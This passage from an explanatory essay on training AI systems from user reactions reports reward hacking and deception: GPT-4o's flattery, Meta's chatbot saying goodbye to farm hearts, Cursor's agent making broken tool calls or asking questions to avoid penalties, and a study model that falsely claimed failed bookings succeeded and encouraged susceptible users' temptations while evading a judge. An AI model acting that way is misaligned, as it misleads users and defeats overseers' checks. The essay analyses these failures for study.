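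This evidence about rewards is indirect, because the descriptions and messages were synthetic and the profiles were in the models' context. But the reward model in RLHI is also given a description of the user before it scores answers, so the same bias could affect its scores. None of these studies trained a reward model on people's own ratings and then checked whether the resulting assistant agreed with those people's mistakes. Such an experiment would need users with known misconceptions and a comparison group whose assistant learned from pooled ratings.

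Kirk and colleagues propose limits at three levels. The law forbids some uses, such as adapting a model to incite genocide. Within the law, each company sets its own rules, for example on whether a model may take up extreme political positions. Users can personalise whatever remains, such as style and reading level.

These limits deal well with harm to other people, but flattery mainly harms the person who asked for it. A gentle critique that leaves out a contradiction breaks no law and could pass as a choice of style. A company would need a separate rule for what personalisation may not change. Jain and colleagues suggest one for personal advice, where a model should take account of how users see themselves but still offer constructive guidance. SLIFT's distinction between Fixes and Specs could help a company apply such a rule. The company would judge errors by a common standard and leave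 only optional preferences to each user. It would have to separate the two reliably, because a user who dislikes criticism could present "don't mention the weaknesses" as a matter of taste.

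## Products retrained on their users' reactions

Much of the evidence on training from feedback comes from small open models, simulated users and old chat logs, but OpenAI, Meta and the makers of the coding tool Cursor have each described what happened when they trained a live product on its users' reactions. In all three cases the measured reactions improved, but the model also picked up a behaviour its developers did not want.

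### GPT-4o in April 2025

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. In one of these changes, OpenAI kept its existing reward signals and added a new one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. The company believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

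Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The formula for preference-based fine-tuning shows how such changes can increase flattery when combined. Suppose flattering critiques score 0.4 lower than candid ones on the main reward, and two new signals each add 0.25 to the score of flattering critiques. With one signal, flattering critiques still score 0.15 lower than candid ones, and training at β = 4 cuts their share from 30% to 19%. With both, they score 0.1 higher, and their share rises from 30% to 39%. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI gives no weights for its real signals. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says each change "may have played a part".

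Before launch, the update's scores on fixed test questions generally looked good. The small group of users who tried it in an A/B test, which gives two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups and compares their reactions, also seemed to like it. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Some of the experts who try each model by hand said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company launched it because of the users' positive reactions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

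For their New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that the company tested several versions of the update on users. Users preferred the answers from the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return each day when using it. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too quick to validate users and prolong conversations.

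The two accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, while three employees told the reporters that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss it.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Users immediately complained about unearned praise, and one got the chatbot to agree that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update.

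OpenAI rolled ChatGPT back to a version from late March, known as GG, which it described as more balanced. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. They report that OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have been worse at maths, science and coding. The rollback therefore removed the worst of the flattery but left some in place.

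The reporters also explain the flattery more simply than OpenAI does, saying the company had given too much weight to conversations that users liked. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the rollback, says something similar, that the update "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI's fuller account, published later, attributes the flattery to several changes. Neither OpenAI nor the reporters describe a training run that left out only the thumbs data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery that data caused.

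### Sycophancy after the rollback

OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, to test for sycophancy before each launch, and to let some volunteers try updates early. It also said that a problem with a model's personality could now block a launch even when the A/B tests looked good.

OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, directly against sycophancy. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test messages, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 (lower is better), GPT-5's standard model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

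The live figures are more useful because they come from a random sample of real answers. But OpenAI measured them itself, and if it used the same grader in training and testing, it could have missed any flattery the grader overlooks.

An outside audit, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), found a change in the same direction. It used a model to play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Research assistants pasted many of these messages into the ChatGPT website by hand, because the website can behave differently from the API, the programming interface that most researchers test. On the website, GPT-4o showed three times as much bad behaviour per turn as GPT-5, on a measure that covered sycophancy, escalation, harmful advice and support for delusions.

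GPT-5 was still sycophantic and rarely pushed back. The website and the API gave different results, especially for GPT-4o, and one API model reversed its behaviour between tests two months apart. An outsider's measurement of a chatbot can therefore go out of date without any announcement.

More recent evidence suggests that the industry as a whole isn't moving towards more flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found that newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones. The average model was about as sycophantic as the chatbot in their main experiment, which was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's initial view.

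The commercial pressure remains. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with people. A memo linked to his message set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

### Meta's Love reactions

People who use Meta's AI chatbot can press and hold an answer to add a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to get more of these reactions. They chose this signal because it was clearly positive and common enough to collect in bulk, although only about 0.1% of answers received one. They also chose it because it was more strongly linked than a thumbs-up to whether new users were still active in their second week.

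The link between hearts and return visits doesn't show that loved answers bring people back. People who already enjoy the chatbot may both give more hearts and return more often, and adjusting for first-day use may not fully account for this.

The team trained a reward model called P[Love] on a million answers to predict how likely an answer was to get a Love reaction (a heart). It predicted these reactions well, and its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the real rate of Love reactions across ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot. But it was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, since users seldom react to a refusal with a heart. High-scoring answers were often warm farewells. The team concluded that P[Love] was probably useful only for tone.

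They therefore combined it with two other reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, both trained on expert annotators' judgements. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every run, and only the weight on Love changed. Each of the three versions then answered at least a million prompts from real users:

| Version | Weight on Love | Change in Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Violations on safety tests | Answers containing "bye" |
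|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Because hearts are rare, a 28% increase means about 280 more per million answers. The 95% confidence interval for the moderate version's gain runs from about 1% to 19%. The true range is probably wider, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person can send many.

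Han and colleagues write that the training maintained helpfulness and safety, but this overstates how helpful the aggressive version remained. Its score was 0.25 lower, which in the Bradley-Terry model means its answers would win about 44% of comparisons on helpfulness, where 50% would mean no loss. The moderate version's answers would win about 48%.

The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, and Love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The aggressive version also began saying goodbye to users who weren't leaving. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, it answered nearly every message with a farewell.

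In the training data, answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average answer to receive a heart, because people often add one at the end of a pleasant conversation. The good conversation led to both the farewell and the heart, but P[Love] learned only that the two go together. Training with P[Love] therefore led the model to say goodbye even when the conversation had not been good.

The team saw no such repetition in the moderate version and judged it the better balance. But its use of "bye" still nearly tripled, and like the aggressive version, it asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. An assistant trained this way might end its critique of the essay with "Keep writing, you've got this!" and never ask who the essay is for.

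To limit the hacking, Meta tried several weights and stopped before it became obvious. For future work, Han and colleagues suggest a stricter method that rewards Love only when an answer also has a high helpfulness score. A farewell would then earn a reward only at the end of a conversation.

### Accepted and rejected code

Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI. SpaceX now owns it and has renamed it Grok Build (Bonifacic, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 30 November 2026). Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so the company quickly learns which suggestions people want.

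Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how they turned those choices into a reward. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward will make no suggestion when acceptance is less likely than that. The real formula also includes other factors, such as the suggestion's length.

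The training method needs data from the current version of the model, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version and watch how people respond to it. This took 1.5 to 2 hours per cycle.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and nearly all of the suggestions that disappeared were ones they would have rejected. This kind of feedback loop reduces errors because the programmer is judging a small piece of code that she was about to write herself, so she can often see at once whether it is right.

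### New checkpoints every five hours

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle in which the company collects billions of tokens from user interactions, converts people's responses into rewards and updates the model's weights. Cursor then runs the new checkpoint (a saved version of the model) through a set of coding tests and releases it if it has not become noticeably worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so the model can change several times a day.

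In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. The team gives no margins of error and doesn't say whether the first two figures are relative changes or percentage points.

Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, explain how Cursor measures these reactions. It checks how much of the agent's code remains after fixed periods, and uses a language model to check users' replies for signs of satisfaction. If a user pastes in an error report, the agent probably failed. Cursor treats a user moving on to the next feature as a strong sign of success.

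A user moving on to the next task is better evidence that the AI's work was good when the task is programming than when it is an essay, because a programmer usually has to get one feature working before building on it. But programmers also move on when they haven't noticed a fault, such as a security hole in code that otherwise works.

Composer learned two ways to avoid penalties without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to open a file or run a program. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls from its training data, so the model learned to avoid the penalty for failing by making an invalid call on tasks where it was likely to fail.

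Under Tab's reward numbers, Composer would have an incentive to make broken calls on hard tasks. If it had a 10% chance of success, an honest attempt would earn 0.10 − 0.25, or −0.15 on average, while a broken call would earn 0. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples. If each one also scored −0.25, an attempt with any chance of success would earn more on average.

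The second hack was harder to recognise because asking a clarifying question is often right when a request is ambiguous. Part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, so it began to ask questions instead of making risky edits. The reward had no point at which asking another question became worse than attempting an edit, so without a change the model would have edited less and less. Cursor noticed the falling rate of edits through its monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise it, though Jackson and colleagues don't describe the new formula.

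In both hacks, doing nothing had become the safest option. Tab's reward makes it the safest option by design, which works because a programmer who sees no suggestion can just keep typing. But someone who has asked an agent for a finished feature is left without it if the agent does nothing.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to get away with, because real users want their work done and will object. They argue that each attempted hack therefore serves as a bug report. This works only if the complaints reach someone. In the first hack, the failed tasks may well have annoyed users, but Cursor was discarding those examples.

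Cursor has since added more precise feedback, because a single bad tool call among hundreds would barely affect a reward for the whole task. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes inserting a short hint at the point where the model went wrong, such as a list of available tools just before it called a tool that didn't exist. The model then learns from the hint by self-distillation, much as Kleine Buening and colleagues' models learned from users' replies.

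### What the A/B tests missed

The three products differ in how easily users could see a mistake, and in how the developers noticed that something had gone wrong:

| Product | When a user can see a mistake | What else limited the model | What revealed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Perhaps weeks later, or never | Existing rewards, which the update had weakened | Testers' unease, then public complaints |
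| Meta AI | At once for a stray "bye", but not for a false fact | Helpfulness and safety rewards with fixed weights | Researchers reading and counting answers |
| Composer | Often within an hour | Coding tests before each release | Monitoring of how often the model made edits |

The last column contains no A/B tests. OpenAI had to withdraw the version that users preferred, and the Meta version that kept saying goodbye received the most Love reactions. The tests worked as designed. Random assignment can show that a new model caused more Love reactions, but not that Love reactions mean better answers. When a company trains a model on a signal and then judges it by the same signal, it can't tell whether the model has improved or has learned to exploit the signal.

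An A/B test also compares whole models. GPT-4o's update included changes to memory and fresher data, so users could have preferred it for those reasons despite the flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment gives this reading some support. They told one version of their chatbot to be more sycophantic and changed nothing else. Participants found that version less useful and less enjoyable, and were slightly less willing to use it again, though the evidence for that last result is weaker. But the added flattery went far beyond what commercial models offer, so a smaller increase might still have pleased people.

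A test can also end before users discover a mistake, and a longer test would help only if they came back to report it. OpenAI's measure of whether users return each day doesn't solve this, because people may return to a chatbot for its praise.

Companies can make these tests more informative by measuring possible harms alongside approval. OpenAI counted sycophantic answers in GPT-5's A/B tests, and it checked for harms again with a later model, according to its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). The later model's scores on a simulated test of emotional reliance had slipped, though not by a statistically significant amount. The company's review of live experiments provided a useful second check and found no increase in undesirable answers. This approach only works for harms that someone has thought to measure, and some are hard to anticipate.

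The strength of the other rewards also mattered. Meta could see what each increase in the weight on Love made worse because it held the other two weights fixed. At the aggressive setting, Love made up 23% of the total weight (0.3 of 1.3), which was enough to produce visible reward hacking. OpenAI changed several things at once and had no measure of what its main reward had been preventing. Cursor's tests before release protect against broken code, but a model that asks too many questions could still pass them.

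All of these companies were reporting on themselves. They chose which failures to describe, and Cursor was writing about a product it sells. Some outside evidence from journalists and academic auditors supports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 is less sycophantic, but suggests that the warnings before the April launch were clearer than the company admitted. Meta and Cursor are the only sources for their own figures.

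Cursor's advantage in speed may also shrink. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer tasks and hear from users only every few hours or less often. They think the feedback will be clearer because people will be judging a finished result. But people will also have more to check, and Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, already describes verification as the biggest emerging bottleneck in AI-assisted programming. A programmer who approves a large change without reading all of it is in much the same position as the user who liked her critique before rereading her essay.

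## What happens over many rounds of learning from users

When a company repeatedly trains a model on its users' reactions, the data from the second round on include answers shaped by the previous round, so a mild preference can build up. In the earlier worked example, four weak rounds raised flattery from 30% to 76%.

This can happen even if nobody rates anything. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies models retrained only on the outputs users pick. For example, the image generator Midjourney offers four pictures, the user enlarges one, and a public dataset collects the enlarged pictures. If users choose from a very large number of options, retraining for *t* rounds has the same effect as preference-based fine-tuning at an optimisation strength of β = *t*. After enough rounds, only the outputs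 with the highest reward remain and variety disappears.

That proof assumes that choices always follow the same reward. In practice, the person or system that interprets users' reactions also makes mistakes, and these can compound. When a system records a failed answer as a success, that answer becomes a training example. The retrained model may then fail more often, which creates more failures that the system could record as successes.

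### Rounds of simulated thumbs-ups

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Meta's Llama 3 8B in rounds of KTO, the method that learns from single ratings. In each round, the latest model held new conversations with simulated users, and another model rated its replies on a scale of 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-ups and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs. The rounds continued until the ratings stopped rising.

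In one setting, users wanted to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event. The booking tool always returned an error that users couldn't see, and they gave low ratings when the model admitted it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it kept asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong, or tried to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by mentioning the weather in New York.

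In another setting, users described a temptation such as gambling, drinking or theft, and rated the model highly when it encouraged them to give in. The original model had gone through safety training and almost never did this, but it began to within a few rounds. When a pharmacist said she was thinking of selling medicine from work to pay for lottery tickets, the trained model called her plan clever.

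The team then had most users reward sound advice and only a susceptible minority reward encouragement. Notes about each user, much like a product's memory, contained clues about that user's group. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

A hint unrelated to gullibility also worked. In a version where half the users were susceptible, the model could tell the two groups apart because one liked red and the other blue. When the groups' opening messages were identical, the model had to rely on their later replies and was less accurate. It gave harmful answers in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others.

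### Safeguards that partly backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety examples into every round. Even when these examples made up 75% of the training data, they did little to stop the model from encouraging harmful wishes. But they improved its scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, making the model look safer than it was. The tests were poor at detecting this behaviour anyway, since the trained model scored the same as the original when 2% of users were susceptible.

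The second safeguard was a judge, GPT-4o-mini, that removed harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version worked best everywhere. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking. The judge could see the hidden errors and had instructions to look for deception about them, but it often missed this subtler behaviour.

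The study's main limitation is that the researchers programmed the simulated users to prefer harmful advice. They also chose settings where they expected problems, and a booking tool that always fails is unrealistic. The results show what this kind of training can produce, but not how often real users would reward such behaviour.

Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority of such users is enough. This is fair, but their 2% was a share of people discussing a temptation with the model, and the simulation scored every conversation. Real users rate fewer than 1% of answers, so a company would get far less feedback from such a minority in each round. The booking result depends less on unusual users, because users can't penalise a lie about an error they can't see.

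### A lower bar for everyone

The model in that study could usually tell what kind of user it was talking to. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a model can't. The team trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B on the reactions of simulated users who wanted emotional support, some of whom secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The current model held new conversations at each of 100 training steps. The team then tested it on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers decide who is at fault in a dispute. Readers had blamed the poster in half of these posts.

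The original model sided with 34% of the posters who were at fault, clearing them without naming anything they had done wrong. This share rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for each 10-point increase in the percentage of validation-seekers among the training users. With no such users, it stayed at 34–36%. The model also sided more often with posters who had done nothing wrong and distinguished the two groups at least as well as before, so training had made it more willing to side with posters in general.

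Asking for honesty made little difference. Among posters at fault, the increase was 11 points for those who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong and 13 points for those who didn't. By the same mechanism, a user who asks for a candid critique of her essay could get a gentler one because other users had wanted praise.

When the training conversations stated each user's goal, the model treated users differently depending on that goal, as it had in the 2024 study. It sided with validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with everyone else. Hiding users' goals from the model may therefore prevent it from targeting a minority, but the minority's taste then affects everybody's answers.

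These users were simulated too, and the main experiments used one small model. Some evidence comes from outside the experiment. Zhang and colleagues tested six published models that other teams had trained for empathy. When posters who were at fault asked for honesty, five of the six sided with them more often than the models they were built from did. The six models had also changed in other ways, so the comparison can't show whether the empathy training was the cause.

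### Small models retrained every night

*Learning through Discernment*, by Sirisilp Kongsilp, follows the process for much longer. It reports on 127 simulated "lives" of small Qwen3 models, some lasting a year. Each day, the model attempted 30 tasks for a simulated user. At night, it trained a small adapter on the attempts that a judge had accepted, while its original weights stayed fixed.

Most lives took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent searches for a product and buys it. An exam on 50 separate tasks scored from 0 to 100 how well the purchases matched the requests. In the first experiment, the lives differed only in how the system judged each attempt:

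| Basis for accepting an attempt | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| True outcome, from the shop's own scoring | 63 |
| User's verdict, read without error | 42 |
| Model's judgement of its own work | 27 |
| Model's judgement after hearing the user | 23 |
| No training | 14 |

Models that judged their own work did well at first, averaging 55 on day 7, close to the 62 of those trained on true outcomes. Their average then fell by about half in a week, even when they heard from the user.

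Kongsilp ran the version that learned from the user five times, for a year each. The average score peaked at 52 around day 6, fell back to its starting level of 15 by day 14, and ended the year at 5, with three of the five runs at zero. A run trained on true outcomes scored 61 on day 365. Three adapter designs meant to protect earlier learning failed to stop the decline over two weeks.

Failures that the self-judging models accepted made up 17–47% of their lessons, but this may not explain the whole gap. With every judge except the true outcome, the agent also got a second try at failed tasks and was trained on pairs of failed and successful attempts. This extra training could have caused some of the harm.

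### When "thank you for trying" counts as success

One remedy is to use a separate model to judge the user's reactions, instead of the model that is learning. Kongsilp trained such a model to read the user's request and reaction, then froze its weights so that the agent's nightly training couldn't distort its judgement. With users who reacted plainly, four of five lives reached 34–59 after two weeks.

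A second version of this reader scored reactions from more realistic users, some of whom gave up politely. One shopper wanted men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60. The agent bought nothing, and the shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left. The reader gave this reaction the top score. In three of the five lives, the agent learned from one to three such messages on the first night, scored 0–3 the next day, and never recovered. In the other two, its score reached 55 and 57.

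The third version followed the stricter labelling rules described earlier. It scored an attempt only if the reaction was a clear verdict on the result, and otherwise abstained. On previously recorded reactions, this reader mistook 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, down from 15.8%. The share of genuine acceptances it recognised also fell, from 70% to 59%.

Four of the five lives with the stricter reader scored 53–60 on day 14, close to the true-outcome lives. The fifth had learned from a single polite give-up on its first night and fell to zero. The other four lives' scores later fell too, to 36–44 on day 30 and 9–22 on day 60, although at least 90% of their lessons were real successes.

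The reason is unknown. These lives learned from about two attempts a day, compared with 20 or 21 when attempts were judged by the true outcome, so they may have had too few good lessons. But lives in an earlier experiment kept their gains for two weeks with even fewer. Kongsilp suggests limiting a true-outcome life to two lessons a day, which would show whether having too few lessons is the cause.

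The stricter reader also had an advantage it wouldn't have with real users. Its labelling guide included an example almost identical to the loafers message, because its designer had already seen the second version fail.

### What the collapsed agents had lost

Across 97 WebShop lives, agents with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to score lower on day 14 (rank correlation −0.81). A correlation of −1 would mean that ranking the agents by their share of failures exactly reversed their ranking by score, and 0 would mean that the two rankings were unrelated.

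The correlation is partly circular, because an agent that has stopped succeeding can supply only failures as lessons. It also reflects the difference between judges, because every life judged by true outcomes had no failed lessons and a high score. Excluding those lives weakens the correlation to −0.61.

The first night is a better test because all the agents start at about the same level. Twenty lives used one of the separate readers for two weeks or more. Seven of them learned from a failure on the first night, and six of those seven ended at 0–3. Of the remaining 13, one never learned anything and ended at 6, and the other 12 ended at 28 or above.

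"Collapse" here mostly meant that the agent stopped buying. The collapsed agents bought something in only 4% of exam tasks, compared with 19% before any training, when the agent usually ran out of its 15 permitted steps. After two weeks of training on true outcomes, the agent bought something in 99% of tasks, but the purchases matched the requests no better than before.

The lessons had therefore changed whether the agent pressed "Buy Now" but had little effect on how well it chose products. That could explain why a few thank-yous were enough to ruin a run, since each one counted as a reward for an attempt that ended without a purchase. Cursor's agent had similarly learned to avoid risky edits when doing nothing was safer. A more complex skill, such as finding contradictions in an essay, might take longer to learn and to lose.

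### When the customer cannot see the result

WebShop's simulated users always knew whether the agent had bought the right product. To remove that advantage, Kongsilp used τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which the agent changes bookings and orders in a database that the customer never sees.

There, the stricter reader interpreted the customers correctly, but the agent had failed in 80% of the conversations it accepted. One customer asked the agent to cancel all their upcoming flights and thanked it at the end, although it hadn't completed the task. The thanks were sincere, like the thumbs-up from the user who hadn't yet noticed the contradiction in her essay. A better reader wouldn't help in either case, because neither person knew anything was wrong.

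Over 30 days, the share of exam tasks that the larger models (1.7 billion weights) completed fell from 23% to 4%. Models of the same size that learned from true outcomes fell from 23% to 13%. About three-quarters of their lessons came from airline tasks, where small models succeed most often. They got somewhat better at those tasks and worse at the other two kinds. Even correct lessons may therefore narrow a model's skills if they are spread unevenly across kinds of task.

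With three lives per condition, the gap between 4% and 13% could be due to chance. The difference was much clearer on airline tasks, where models trained on true outcomes ended at 35% and those trained on customers' reactions ended at 2%. Kongsilp recommends learning from a user's verdict only where the user can check the result, adding verified outcomes where available, and balancing the lessons across skills.

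### Rounds that correct mistakes

Repeated training can also reduce errors. A reward model often misjudges answers because training pushes the main model towards answers unlike those the raters saw. If raters judge the new answers before the next round, retraining the reward model on their judgements can correct its errors.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds, using a larger reward model in place of human raters, as Gao and colleagues did. Over-optimisation shrank and the true score rose each round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some over-optimisation always remained. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest. Restarting each round from the base policy was safest, while models that built on the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

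In that experiment, the raters' judgements were correct by definition. New ratings from users who enjoy flattery would train the reward model to predict that preference more accurately.

Objective checks avoid this problem. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025), a small Qwen3 model learned from its own solutions to planning problems after a validation step removed the bad ones. Within five rounds, its performance more than doubled in every area tested. According to the paper, when users do the selecting, their choices create an implicit reward that may be hard to control.

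Meta has published a record of many rounds of learning from real users. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Eight of these versions came out after the public launch in July 2024, and seven of the eight increased engagement in week-long A/B tests.

The exception was version 12. One of the team's reward models, trained on conversations with the public, gave it a win rate of 70.7% against the previous version, but a second, trained on internal conversations, gave it only 43.7%. In the A/B test, engagement depth fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that version 12 had been over-optimised for the first reward model, and now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

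Emoji use had also jumped in versions 11 and 12, but it fell in later versions after the team changed its annotation guidelines and training data. Nie and colleagues see this as evidence that repeated training corrects itself when developers monitor it closely. They considered user signals too noisy to be the main reward, and used predicted thumbs-ups only to help select training examples.

But Meta measured success by engagement, and version 12's failure was easy to see because engagement dropped. Version 11 had the same emoji habit and raised the depth of engagement by 18.2%. If a new version flattered people and they chatted longer as a result, these tests would count it as an improvement.

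### Keeping some data the same in every round

Developers can also stop the loop from feeding entirely on itself by adding the same fixed set of examples to each round. Suppose users compare two critiques at a time and prefer a flattering one to a candid one 62% of the time. The next model learns to imitate a mixture of the critiques they picked and a fixed set in which 30% are flattering. If *p* is the current share of flattery and *s* is the share of fixed data, the next share is

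s × 0.30 + (1 − s) × (p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.62)

The term p² covers pairs in which both critiques flatter, and 2p(1 − p) covers pairs with one of each. Starting at 30%, repeated rounds lead to these results:

| Fixed data in each round | Share of flattery in the long run |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 73% |
| 25% | 48% |
| 50% | 35% |

If the developer adds no fixed data, the share of flattery reaches 83% after ten rounds and keeps rising. Adding fixed data makes the share settle at a level that depends on the amount added.

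*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result that also covers users whose tastes drift towards what the model shows them. With enough fixed data, the model and its users reach the same final state wherever they start. Without fixed data, one kind of output can displace all others. The proof of this covers only outputs that already dominate and closely match users' tastes, so it doesn't show that every small early advantage leads to this outcome.

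*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) finds that a relatively small amount of real text can stabilise a language model even when most of its training data come from earlier models. But a stable model can still behave badly. In the essay example, with 10% fixed data, flattery stops growing only when it reaches 73%. The fixed examples also need to be good, because the model will keep returning to their faults.

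### Asking again once the outcome is known

None of these methods gives the user information she lacked when she reacted. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting feedback after people have seen the consequences of the advice. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes harmful, so the method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, simulates them.

The researchers trained small Llama models as shopping assistants. A larger model played the customer, asked about products, and decided what to buy. In the ordinary version, the customer judged the assistant right after the conversation. In the hindsight version, the customer first found out whether the product met its needs.

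What an assistant can gain by misleading a user depends on when the user rates it. If a customer needs an 8K television and none of the options has that resolution, a false assurance earns a good rating at first but a bad one once the customer discovers the truth. Rating the assistant after a simulated outcome can also help, even if the simulation is inaccurate, as long as the assistant's claims can't influence that outcome.

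Liang and colleagues then tested one assistant of each kind with 200 people. Each participant had a requirement, questioned the assistant, and decided whether to buy. Participants rated the assistant, learned whether any product they had bought met the requirement, and rated it again. Buyers could also return the product, which the researchers used to measure regret. These are the averages:

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
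|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Usefulness was −1 for buying an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. On average, people using the first assistant would have been better off buying nothing. An A/B test that collected only immediate ratings would have found almost no difference between the two assistants.

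Shopping suits this method because a product either meets the requirement or doesn't, and the simulation can look up the answer. To simulate the outcome of an essay critique, a model would have to predict how a teacher would mark the revised draft, which means finding the contradiction that the first critique missed. The study also didn't repeat the process over many rounds, so it doesn't show whether the benefit would last.

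Some products can observe real outcomes instead. Cursor checks how much of its agent's code remains after fixed periods, and Kongsilp suggests learning from returned items and cancelled bookings, since people don't keep purchases they don't want just to be polite. For essays, an assistant could ask the user a few weeks later what her teacher thought. But few people would reply, and a company that retrains its model every few hours would have released many new versions by then.

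## How AI answers change the users who rate them

Most of the calculations so far kept the user's taste fixed while the model changed. But an answer can also change what its reader believes, wants or expects, and therefore how she reacts to the next one. After a term of gentle critiques, the user with the essay might be more confident that her arguments are sound, or might mistake a candid critique for rudeness. Her ratings would still be sincere, but they would partly reflect the model's earlier influence on her.

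### A small bias that came back larger

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) traces a bias from people to a machine and back to people. Fifty people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Half the groups were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 judgements, and it chose "more sad" for 65% of new groups.

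Another 50 people then worked alongside the network. On each trial they gave an answer, saw the network's answer, and could change their own. Participants had called 49.9% of groups sad when working alone. In the answers they gave before seeing the network's, this rose to 50.7% in the first block of trials with the network and 61.4% in the last, so their own judgement had shifted.

No similar effect appeared when people took the network's place. Participants changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the network but only 11% of disagreements with another person. Much of this difference came from the AI label, because the 11% figure rose to 32% when the researchers presented human answers as an AI's.

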